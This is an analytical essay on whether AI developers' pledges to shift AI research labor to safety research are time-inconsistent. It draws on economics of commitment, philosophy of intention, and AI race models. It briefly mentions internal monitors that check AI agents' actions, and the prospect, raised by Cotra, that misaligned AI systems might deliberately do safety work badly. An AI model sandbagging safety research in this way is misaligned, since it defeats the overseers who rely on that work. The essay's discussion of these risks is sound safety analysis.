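# Time Inconsistency in Promises to Redirect AI Research Labor to Safety

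## The promise to turn AI research labor toward safety

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies increasingly use their own systems to do the research that goes into the next ones. The same systems could study how to keep their successors safe, and the leading developers say they intend to use them for this too. In the usual plan, once AI does much of the research inside a company, the company moves a large part of that labor from capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, to safety research. Safety research here means checking that the systems pursue what their developers intend, limiting the damage if they do not, and building defenses against misuse.

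Redirecting AI labor to safety is an attractive plan because the technology that creates the danger would also supply the labor to deal with it. But the plan depends on a future decision, made when rivals may be close and the same labor could be earning money or extending a lead. The plan may therefore be what economists call time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan to announce today but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

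### AI research labor and the compute behind it

AI research labor is research work that AI systems do inside an AI developer, such as writing code, launching experiments, finding bugs, and analyzing results. Usually an "agent" does this work, meaning a model that pursues a task for minutes or hours with tools such as a code editor. Copying a trained model is almost free, but running the copy and its experiments occupies computer chips, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many agents at once. This processing capacity, called compute, limits AI labor roughly as a payroll budget limits a human staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September 6 post about the use of AI inside the company, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI processing a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile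 was using more than $7,000.

Compute is one limit, and human review can be another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's AI system, Claude, now generates so much code that human review has become the constraint. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as such bottlenecks diminish.

A developer that wants more people working on safety has to hire or retrain them, which takes months at best. Moving an AI agent to safety work takes new instructions, access to the relevant code and data, and chips to run on. OpenAI's records from the summer of 2026 show that chips can be reassigned within a week. On August 7 the company restricted work on Astra, its new flagship model, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, in the training runs that OpenAI analyzed, the processors allocated to Astra-class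 models fell by 59.2 percent, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. This offset about 85 percent of the fall, so the total hardly changed. Colleagues reported that researchers had found other uses for the capacity. The chips went to whatever researchers found most useful next, and nothing in the episode suggests that this would be safety research unless somebody decided so.

Chips can be moved from one kind of research to another more easily than AI systems' skills can. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that she expects agents to perform worse the further a task is from software engineering and machine-learning research, where a system in training gets quick and clear feedback. Their skills in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design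 may lag well behind. But much of technical safety research resembles machine-learning research, and the safety researchers she knows already get big speedups from AI, so a fast transfer of AI labor to that part of safety research looks feasible.

### How much of the research AI already does

The plan would be idle speculation if AI could do little research. Two developers published figures on this in September 2026.

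Anthropic's new index rates its research and development tasks on a scale devised by the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

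OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its research organization now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The ratio compares working time, not output. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

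The companies reported these numbers themselves, and each chose its own measure. Anthropic built its index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it calls its measurements preliminary. METR, an outside evaluator, has criticized evidence of this general kind before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report of February 2026 and not the September index, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but it is harder to doubt that AI now does a substantial part of the work, given the number of agents and the money spent running them.

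### What the developers say they will do with it

Google DeepMind comes closest to stating an amount. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect AI first to assist the company's safety researchers, then to take over increasingly complex tasks, and ultimately to perform "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". Their reason is that if automated research builds on its own results, there may be very little calendar time to notice a new risk and respond to it, so the response has to accelerate as well. They expect the handover itself to be a period of elevated risk, and they want methods that let people efficiently verify safety research done by AI. They treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the intended goals), not as the primary aim. The paper still broadly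 reflects current policy. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call it the best place to read their team's overarching vision. They now work more on aligning present-day Gemini models, partly because near-future ones may drive AI research.

OpenAI gives help with safety as one of its reasons for automating research: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." The company admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to fully automated self-improvement, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. It promises to slow or stop development when it finds a risk unacceptable. OpenAI does not say in the post how many of the automated researchers will work on safety.

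Anthropic's case rests more on practice. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives internal evidence of how much AI has sped up AI development and calls for a verifiable way for developers in several countries to slow down or pause together. The September disclosures then showed automated systems already doing safety work. A monitor checks every action by agents on the main internal platform before it takes effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a person. Raj reports that in a sample week of July, safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute, and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. These shares are from a past week and do not commit the company to any future level.

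A reallocation pledge is a promise made now to raise safety's share of AI research labor later. None of these statements goes that far. Google DeepMind's is the easiest to mistake for such a pledge, but "the vast majority" refers to the share of safety research done by AI rather than the share of AI labor spent on safety. Suppose a developer has the equivalent of 100,000 AI researchers and assigns 100 of them to safety alongside ten humans. AI then does about 91 percent of the safety research, while safety gets 0.1 percent of the AI labor.

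### Crunch time and the missing number

The figure of 100 in 100,000 is Cotra's. She told 80,000 Hours that all three companies have stated safety plans in which AI takes a growing role, and that some are more explicit than others about a specific period when this will matter most. She calls that period crunch time, the stretch of perhaps a year or less when AI greatly speeds up AI research but people can still control the AI. In her default scenario, systems far beyond human ability arrive about twelve months after AI research is automated, and progress that might otherwise have taken ten or twenty years could happen in one or two.

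The plan needs a period when AI is useful but still controllable. If AI passed from useful to uncontrollable within days, nobody would have time to redirect its labor. There would also be little useful safety labor to redirect if systems became superb at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that misaligned systems would deliberately do safety work badly, although she is fairly optimistic that control techniques can get useful work out of early ones. She would much prefer the transition to take ten years or more rather than one, and sees redirection as compatible with a pause. By default, nearly all AI labor goes into further AI progress. A full pause would reduce that share to zero, and a developer can choose any level in between.

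She observes that none of the three developers has said which point it would choose. They give no figure for the fraction of their AI or human labor that will go to safety at that stage. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute in 2023, but that was a share of the compute it had secured by then, not of its AI labor at crunch time.

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail at this point. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had expected her to say that alignment might prove too hard. She granted that possibility but thought it more likely that companies would never redirect much labor, because of competitive pressure to stay ahead. She therefore guesses that perhaps 100 of 100,000 AI workers would end up on safety, though no data supports that figure. Her argument does not depend on it, because a plan without a number gives outsiders nothing to hold a company to and gives its managers nothing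 to budget for. She would prefer that developers shift more labor to safety step by step as their systems improve, so that no company has to make one enormous jump at the end, which large corporations are bad at doing.

### The safety share and its denominator

The missing number is a safety share, the fraction of a developer's research labor or research compute that goes to safety. This percentage can't be interpreted without knowing what total it refers to.

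A hypothetical developer has 100 safety staff and 600,000 chips. It uses 100,000 of the chips for research and the rest to serve customers and train the models it sells. One safety project occupies 20 of the safety staff and uses 6,000 chips. The developer could truthfully say that the project takes 20 percent of safety staff time, 6 percent of research compute or 1 percent of total compute. A share can also rise even if the project gets no more staff or chips. If the developer moves 10,000 chips from its other research to serving customers, the project's share of research compute rises from 6 percent to 6.7 percent.

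Cotra would like companies to disclose separately how they divide human labor, internal use of AI systems, and fine-tuning effort between safety and capabilities. These divisions can change at different rates. People may make up most of a safety team today but a trivial part of it at crunch time, when a promise expressed in staff would be very easy to keep. Absolute amounts can also mislead. Cotra notes that a hundred tireless AI safety researchers might well exceed the human team that a company had before. The company could then truthfully announce that it had never done more for safety while 99.9 percent of its AI labor went elsewhere.

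Insincerity doesn't explain all of this. When OpenAI published its figures on automated research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own account of the growing dangers. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic holds that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about holding back while an incautious rival races ahead. People who write such things take the danger seriously, but they have also already made the argument that a developer would find most persuasive at crunch time for leaving its chips where they are. A company might therefore make the promise sincerely, foresee the pressure, and still fail to keep it.

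## What time inconsistency is

A promise can fail even when the person who made it was sincere, calculated correctly and had no bad luck. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods and decides today how best to consume it over the coming years. He concluded that this person, if free to reconsider later, would generally not follow the plan, even if all their expectations about their future desires and means had proved right.

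Time inconsistency arises from how people discount, or give less weight to benefits that are further off. In an invented example, someone gives full weight to a benefit today, a weight of 0.6 to one a year away, and 0.54 to one two years away. Offered 100 in one year or 120 in two, this person plans to wait, because 120 × 0.54 is 64.8 and 100 × 0.6 is 60. A year later, the smaller reward is available at once and counts for 100, while the larger is still a year away and counts for 72, so the person takes the smaller one. Strotz proved that a person avoids such reversals only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each further year of delay. If the weight were multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay, this person would prefer the larger reward on both dates.

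Managers may well discount as Strotz described, since a product launch can seem more important when it is a month away than when it is two years away. But a promise to move AI labor to safety can fail even if they weigh near and distant benefits equally, for a reason that two other economists found in government policy.

### A government whose aims never change

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses patents as one of its examples. A government wants the public to benefit as much as possible from new inventions. It announces that whoever invents a new drug, say, will get a patent, an exclusive right to sell it for some years. Companies spend money on research because they expect the patent. Once the drug exists, nobody can undo the research, so the patent's only remaining effect is to keep the price high and some patients without the drug. The best policy is then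 to cancel the patent. But if companies expect the government to cancel it, they will not do the research, and there will be no drug.

The government's preferences stay the same throughout this story. It likes a drug without a patent best, a drug with a patent second, and no drug least. Before the research, promising a patent protects it from ending up with no drug. Once the drug exists, the government can get its first choice instead of its second by breaking the promise. Kydland and Prescott assumed a fixed social objective that everyone agrees on, and policymakers who know the size and timing of their policies' effects. They argued that even these policymakers should follow rules instead of choosing afresh each time, and that the case for rules does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil".

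Their other short example shows that a promise of this kind can fail long before the time comes to keep it. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it says that it will not pay for dams there. Even if it means this, people thinking of building have no reason to believe it, because they know that dams will be the government's best choice once the houses stand. They build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

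The mathematics isolates what the two cases share. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the public does now and later, π₂ the policy that the government will choose later, and S social welfare. X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which the public's decisions depend on policy and on its own earlier decisions. When the later date comes, the government treats x₁ as settled. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would take one more effect into account:

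(∂X₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The first factor measures how much the expected policy changes what the public does now. The second measures how much that change affects welfare, directly and through what the public does later. If either factor is zero, the best policy to announce is also the best to carry out. This type of time inconsistency therefore arises only if other people act on their expectations before the promise falls due and the promisor cares what they do.

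Kydland and Prescott's use of "consistent" can mislead. They call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at every date given what has already happened, so a government that cancels patents is acting consistently, and the better plan of honoring them is inconsistent. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics considered time inconsistency the key insight of their 1977 paper.

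### The developer's promise in numbers

A developer that makes a reallocation pledge is in much the same position as the government that promises patents. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose a developer is racing a close rival for a prize worth 100, such as a dominant position in the market for advanced AI. It has promised to raise the share of its AI research labor that goes to safety at crunch time. If it keeps the promise, it has a 45 percent chance of the prize and a 6 percent chance of a catastrophe, which would be a loss of 150 for the developer. Keeping the promise is therefore worth 45 − 9 = 36. If it leaves the labor on capabilities research, its chance of the prize rises to 60 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent. Breaking the promise is therefore worth 60 − 18 = 42.

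The company also benefits from the pledge before it has to keep it. If people believe the pledge today, researchers who care about safety join the company, investors worry less and regulators are more lenient. Together, these benefits are worth 10.

| | Worth on the day | Benefit of being believed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise believed and kept | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| No promise, or nobody believes it | 42 | 0 | 42 |
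| Promise believed and broken | 42 | 10 | 52 |

Today, making and keeping the promise is worth 46 to the developer, while making no promise is worth 42. When the time comes to keep the promise, the developer already has the 10 and cannot lose it, so it compares 36 with 42 and gains 6 by breaking its word. Neither its information nor its preferences have changed. If recruits, investors and regulators can do the same calculation, they will not believe the promise, and the developer will end up with 42, which is 4 less than if it could commit itself.

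In general, on the day the promise comes due, let K be the value of keeping it and R the value of reneging, and let B be the value of being believed. The promise is time-inconsistent when K < R < K + B. In the example, 36 < 42 < 46. If being believed were worth only 5, a kept promise would be worth 41 in total, and the developer would be better off never making one. Its problem would then be that redirecting labor to safety isn't worthwhile even when the promise is believed, which is perhaps worse than time inconsistency.

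The result also depends on how close the rival is. If the rival is far behind, moving labor to safety might lower the chance of winning only to 57 percent. Keeping the promise is then worth 57 − 9 = 48 on the day, which beats 42, and the problem disappears. The developer keeps its promise as long as its chance of winning stays above 51 percent, a drop of less than nine percentage points. Even with the close rival, it would keep its promise if it stood to lose more than 250 from a catastrophe, instead of 150.

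Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, though. If the total harm is 1,000, including 150 to the developer, breaking the promise adds 60 in expected harm, because it raises the risk by six percentage points. The developer bears 9 of that 60 and gains 15 from its better chance of the prize. This differs from the economists' case. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why citizens complain about a greedy despot, and that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because trouble arises even when all households are identical, with the same tastes. The developer's interests do differ from the public's, and it also cannot keep to a plan that would serve its own interests. Solving this inability to commit would be worth 4 to the developer and far more to everyone else.

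### Other reasons for breaking a promise

People break promises for many reasons, and an outsider who sees only the broken promise can easily confuse them. An insincere promisor never meant to keep the promise. In the example, an insincere developer is aiming for the 52 in the last row of the table. Time inconsistency concerns the promisor's incentives and insincerity concerns its state of mind, so a promise may have both faults or only one. Consider a chief executive who hopes to keep the pledge but has never asked what she would have to give up to do so, because she suspects the answer. Strotz used the term "spendthrifts" for people who do not recognize that they will abandon their own plans. Their resolutions are sincere, but her ignorance is partly deliberate, so she is closer to a liar than they are. Her pledge is time-inconsistent whether or not one considers her sincere.

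New information is a more respectable reason for breaking a promise. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, a philosophical paper about when it is rational to keep one's word, allows that people may reasonably change their minds when they find that they misjudged the original situation, or that the present one differs significantly from what they had reason to expect. The case is less clear when the promisor knew the news might come. Suppose that the developer, when it makes the pledge, thinks a close rival and a distant one equally likely. Keeping the promise in both cases is worth (36 + 48) / 2 = 42 on average, plus 10 for being believed, or 52 in total. Promising to keep the pledge only when the rival is distant is worth (42 + 48) / 2 = 45 on average, plus 5 if the weaker promise earns half the credit, or 50 in total. The unconditional promise is therefore the better plan, even though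 it requires keeping the pledge against a close rival. If the rival does turn out to be close, breaking the pledge is reneging, because the developer had already accounted for that possibility when it made the promise.

If managers come to care less about safety for reasons nobody could have predicted, their values have changed, and this is not time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott distinguish their problem from an earlier model by the economist Robert Pollak, in which successive generations want different things. Strotz's case has elements of both changing preferences and time inconsistency. He observed that his pleasure in drinking champagne next September 26 might count for more as the date approached, or might count for a fixed amount because September 26 was his birthday. In the first case, his ranking of that date against another can reverse, so in one sense his preferences change.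 But the rule that generates them stays the same, and he can predict the reversal exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a familiar example, a person who always plans to start saving for retirement after just one more indulgence. A laboratory that always plans to raise its safety share after just one more launch is time-inconsistent in the same way, because anyone could have foreseen that its plan would change.

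Sometimes a different person has to keep the promise. A new chief executive who has always thought the pledge foolish can drop it without being inconsistent, but a successor who shares her predecessor's aims and drops it because doing so yields 42 units rather than 36 faces the same problem he did. Turnover is hardest to classify when the pressure to break the promise causes it. As crunch time approaches, a board may replace a cautious executive with a more competitive one because the cautious one would have kept the pledge. The decision-maker has changed, but the board made the change to gain the same 6 units, and the promise was the company's. Strotz doubted that even an individual could be firmly counted as one person rather than several, and described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals."

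### Whether a developer can intend to keep such a promise

A developer that foresees all this may not be able to make the promise sincerely. The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised the general question in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If you have the intention at midnight, you will be paid hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

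A million dollars is worth a day of illness, so you have an excellent reason to form the intention. But you know now that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only cause you pain. It seems that you cannot intend to do what you know you will have no reason to do, just as you cannot believe that it is raining because somebody offers to pay you to believe it. Kavka concluded that people cannot always form the intentions they want to form. According to *Just Imagine* (2023), he came to the puzzle from the problem of deterrence, where an agent may need to intend to retaliate to prevent an act, yet would have no reason to retaliate if the act happened anyway.

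In the developer's case, the 10 units of trust correspond to the million dollars, and the 6 units lost on the day correspond to the illness. The two cases differ in two ways. Recruits cannot inspect the developer's intention, as the billionaire is supposed to do, so they have to judge by words and conduct. Keeping the pledge also makes a catastrophe less likely and honors a commitment to other people, whereas drinking the toxin helps nobody. If the developer's managers valued either of these at more than 6 units, keeping the pledge would be their best choice on the day and the puzzle would not arise.

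Gauthier argues that one can rationally keep such a commitment even without these moral reasons. His main example, adapted from David Hume, involves two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours in two weeks, and we each do better if we harvest together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am selling my farm and retiring to Florida, and I have no feelings about you either way, so after my own harvest I will gain nothing by helping with yours. You know this, so you don't help me, and we both end up worse off. A developer that expects crunch time to settle the race for good resembles the departing farmer, because it would have little further use for the trust of its rivals or recruits.

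Gauthier proposes evaluating ways of deliberating instead of single actions. He argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it recommends. Someone who always does what is best at the moment of acting cannot sincerely offer to return help, so they never receive any and do worse than someone who can offer assurances because they honor them. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would have the best outcome, but nobody can plan this, because an assurance is not sincere if the person giving it plans to break it. For the developer, this rules out the plan that yields 52 and leaves the plans that yield 46 and 42.

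On this view, not every assurance deserves to be honored. Gauthier's test is whether honoring the assurance now leaves you better off than if you had given none. A promise to meet someone tomorrow come what may fails if you had forgotten an important interview that you need to prepare for. An offer of $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 passes if the object is worth $100 to you, so you have to pay the full price even though you bargained badly. The developer's pledge also passes, because honoring it yields 46, compared with 42 if the developer had made no pledge. It would fail if being believed had been worth only 5.

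Edward McClennen reached a similar position, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person adopts the plan that is best as a whole and later carries it out because they adopted it, without needing any outside constraint. Strotz had assumed that people who foresee that they will abandon their plan must either bind themselves or settle for the best plan they will actually follow. A resolute developer would make the pledge, keep it without binding itself, and collect 46. Commentators disagree about whether McClennen meant a power to commit oneself internally or a different way of valuing options once a plan is under way.

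The obvious objection is that nothing the developer does when the promise comes due can affect benefits it has already received. It has its recruits and its investors' money either way, and 42 is still more than 36. Gauthier imagines a critic who makes a subtle version of this objection. The critic grants that it may be rational to turn yourself into someone who honors assurances, but says that honoring them remains irrational, so you would be making yourself usefully irrational. Gauthier finds no contradiction in this position, but replies that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating and that an account without this defect is preferable if one is available. This reply is weaker than it may look, because a critic can accept that good reasoning sometimes leaves people worse off when others reward them for reasoning badly.

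The philosopher Derek Parfit supports such a critic with an extreme example in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two people are alone on an island, and one tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's best defense is to become someone who ignores threats, and the victim succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. If a useful disposition makes the acts that flow from it rational, it is rational for the victim to refuse to hand over the coconut and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. The 1994 test avoids it, because death leaves the victim worse off than never having adopted the policy. Macintosh (2022) lists the same condition among Gauthier's principles: a rational person drops an intention when she expects that carrying it out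 would make her worse off than if she had never formed it. But under the revised view, anyone who relies on the developer's word has to worry that the developer will recalculate when the pledge comes due and find that keeping it would be worse than never having made it.

Other critics reject the step from intention to action. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy argues that a good reason for having an intention does not carry over to the act, and that neither Gauthier's appeal to self-interest nor the idea that an intention is a promise to oneself changes this. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticizes both Gauthier and McClennen and critically examines the lessons Kavka drew. The puzzle remains open, and *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) notes that philosophers of action generally expect it to reveal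 some limit on forming intentions but disagree about what the limit is. *Intentions, action, and reasons* (Semerani 2025) discusses the proposal that the million dollars is a reason for being in a certain state of mind and so no real reason to intend anything.

I think resolute choice is the weaker side of this argument, but a developer could be sincere even if Kavka was right. Kavka's puzzle works because you know in advance that you will have no reason to drink the toxin. A developer does not know in 2026 how close its rivals will be at crunch time. If it thinks they will probably be far behind, it can expect to have a good reason to keep its pledge and can honestly intend to keep it. A recruit who correctly judges that the company is sincere has still not learned what it would do in a close race.

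## Why a developer may prefer not to switch when the moment comes

Cotra guesses that perhaps 100 of 100,000 AI workers would end up on safety, and she considers this the most likely way for the plan to fail. Her guess is about what companies will want. She told 80,000 Hours that redirection would not be in the leading company's narrow interest, even after a clear warning, because a rival could catch up while the leader slowed down.

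Rivals, waiting customers, and the growing value of capabilities research could each make a developer less willing to switch. A willing developer might still fail to switch because it decides slowly, cannot tell whether the moment has come, or has lost the people who made the promise. There is a serious objection to each of these six reasons.

### Close rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it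 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and its probability of building a successful AI would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), which limits the leader's safety level to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the probability of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers this to 40 percent, and a leader whose lead is at least e can be completely safe.

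Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result by showing that rivals who learn where they stand compete less if they are far apart but cut corners if they are close. Cotra bets that the leading few companies will be close, within a month of each other, when AI starts to automate much of AI research.

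Switching would set a developer back against its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates the size of this setback in a scenario whose numbers are illustrative, not measured. Three evenly matched labs each put half their compute into capabilities research. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that cut this share to 25 percent would take about 22 months. The delay is fairly small because halving research compute slows research by less than half, and because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. Each month of delay lowers a lab's odds against each rival by about 7 percent. If one lab made the cut alone, its chance of winning the main commercial prize would therefore fall from 33 percent to about 27 percent.

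Gan then calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce accumulated risk before a lab accepted it. With N labs, the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly loss from waiting for the payoff, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. N multiplies r because each lab bears only one Nth of the danger its own speed adds. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the threshold for the same delay would be 0.25 percent. Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to slow down, because each would gain by speeding up again.

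The 8.3 percent threshold is weak evidence that real competition is this strong. Gan chose κ to make the model's labs race at the assumed speed, so the figure shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. It argues that people may overestimate the rewards of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Cotra points out that when progress speeds up further progress, the company that reaches a milestone first can pull further ahead. That would give it the lead that safety requires in Armstrong's model, but only later. At the start of crunch time, when safety research has the most time left to be useful, the prospect of pulling ahead is a reason to race harder.

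### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, while a single round paid at most 2.4. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

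Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

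Many of these choices were expensive. A race was expected to last nine rounds. Over that length, a player in the 90 percent group who always chose unsafe development against a rival who never did would earn about 12 units on average, compared with 59 for playing safe and sharing the prize. Some players may have cared more about winning than about money, and others may have chosen carelessly. The study's model of the game fitted the data best when it allowed for a lot of noise.

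They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not predicted. A rival's unsafe choice in one round roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next. This was the strongest pattern, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression they had planned in advance. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but in the main regressions the effect was clearest after both players had just chosen safe development, and it was significant in only one of the two full versions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113).

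A twenty-minute game with a bonus of at most £5 is weak evidence about a company with a board, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people play less safely than they would have alone. The setback hit only a winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hit everyone. No player had promised to play safe, so the game did not test whether people keep promises under pressure. The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that players responded to a rival's last move, since developers also watch each other closely. If developers respond in the same way, one developer's broken pledge could lead others to break theirs.

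### Scarce chips and waiting customers

A developer could take chips for safety from its customers rather than from its capabilities research. It would keep its place in the race but have to turn away paying work. Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before offering shares to the public, gives some idea of the pressure. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the statement says that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity and describes the company's chips as one pool that serves research, model development, customers and internal use.

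The accounts also show that serving paying customers took a surprisingly small share of Anthropic's compute spending, at most 38 percent in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Research, model development, internal use and free users took the rest. Gan infers that the company sells less than its customers would buy because it values the chips more in research. A developer that already limits sales to keep chips for research could also do so to keep chips for safety work.

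Suppose a developer in Gan's scenario gives up 11.5 percent of the services it would have provided over the 18 months and uses the chips for safety, most heavily at the beginning. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic starting estimate. Every new capability still arrives on its original date. This is a strong objection to the idea that a developer must lose its competitive position if it invests in safety.

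But Gan measures lost service rather than lost revenue, and assumes that the stock of chips grows at the same rate whatever the developer does. Sales help to pay for the next chips. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold in a year, to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and a company growing at that rate would find it hard to tell investors that it was turning customers away. Similarly, Cotra warns that companies may charge charities a very high price for AI labor at crunch time, because the same chips could be training more powerful AI. A safety team inside the company competes for the same chips and brings in no revenue to offset the cost.

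### The value of an hour of research

Once AI speeds up AI research, each hour of capabilities research produces more. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced systems do research ten times as fast as the first ones on the same compute. The labs take about 15 months to make the first half of that progress and only three to make the second. A company that gave up a week of capabilities research near the end would fall much further behind than if it had done so a year earlier.

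That comparison exaggerates the loss if what matters is who finishes first. In Gan's equations, finishing takes a fixed total of research effort, counted before the boost from better AI. Giving up a given amount of this effort therefore delays the finish by the same amount of time, whether the developer does so early or late. The gap that opens near the end looks larger only because everyone is moving faster, including the company that has to cross it.

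Safety research may also become more valuable at the same time. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and that safety knowledge gained earlier reduces the danger from every later system. Both assumptions favor moving labor to safety near the start of crunch time. In the basic version of the scenario, however, better AI makes capabilities research ten times faster but does not speed up safety research. If AI helps safety researchers as much as Cotra's acquaintances say it helps them now, the case for switching is stronger than in the basic version. The developer's own interests would still favor capabilities research to some extent, because the developer keeps most of the commercial gain and bears only part of the harm.

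### Slow decisions and unclear signals

A switch would require a large company to make a big decision quickly. Cotra knows how hard this can be from Open Philanthropy, where a junior employee usually proposed a grant and two to four layers of managers then approved it. An organization that wanted to move a billion dollars into AI labor would need a different process, because nobody would leave a decision that large to a junior employee. Wiblin suggested that AI companies might face the same difficulty and spend most of a short window debating what to do.

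OpenAI moved a large share of its processors between models within a week in August 2026, so a switch can be quick, but those processors went to work that researchers already wanted to do. Putting tens of thousands of agents on safety would take a long list of well-specified problems, reliable ways to check the results, and people to supervise. A developer can prepare all of this years ahead at modest cost. A developer that hasn't done so by crunch time can truthfully say it isn't ready to switch, but it will have caused the delay itself.

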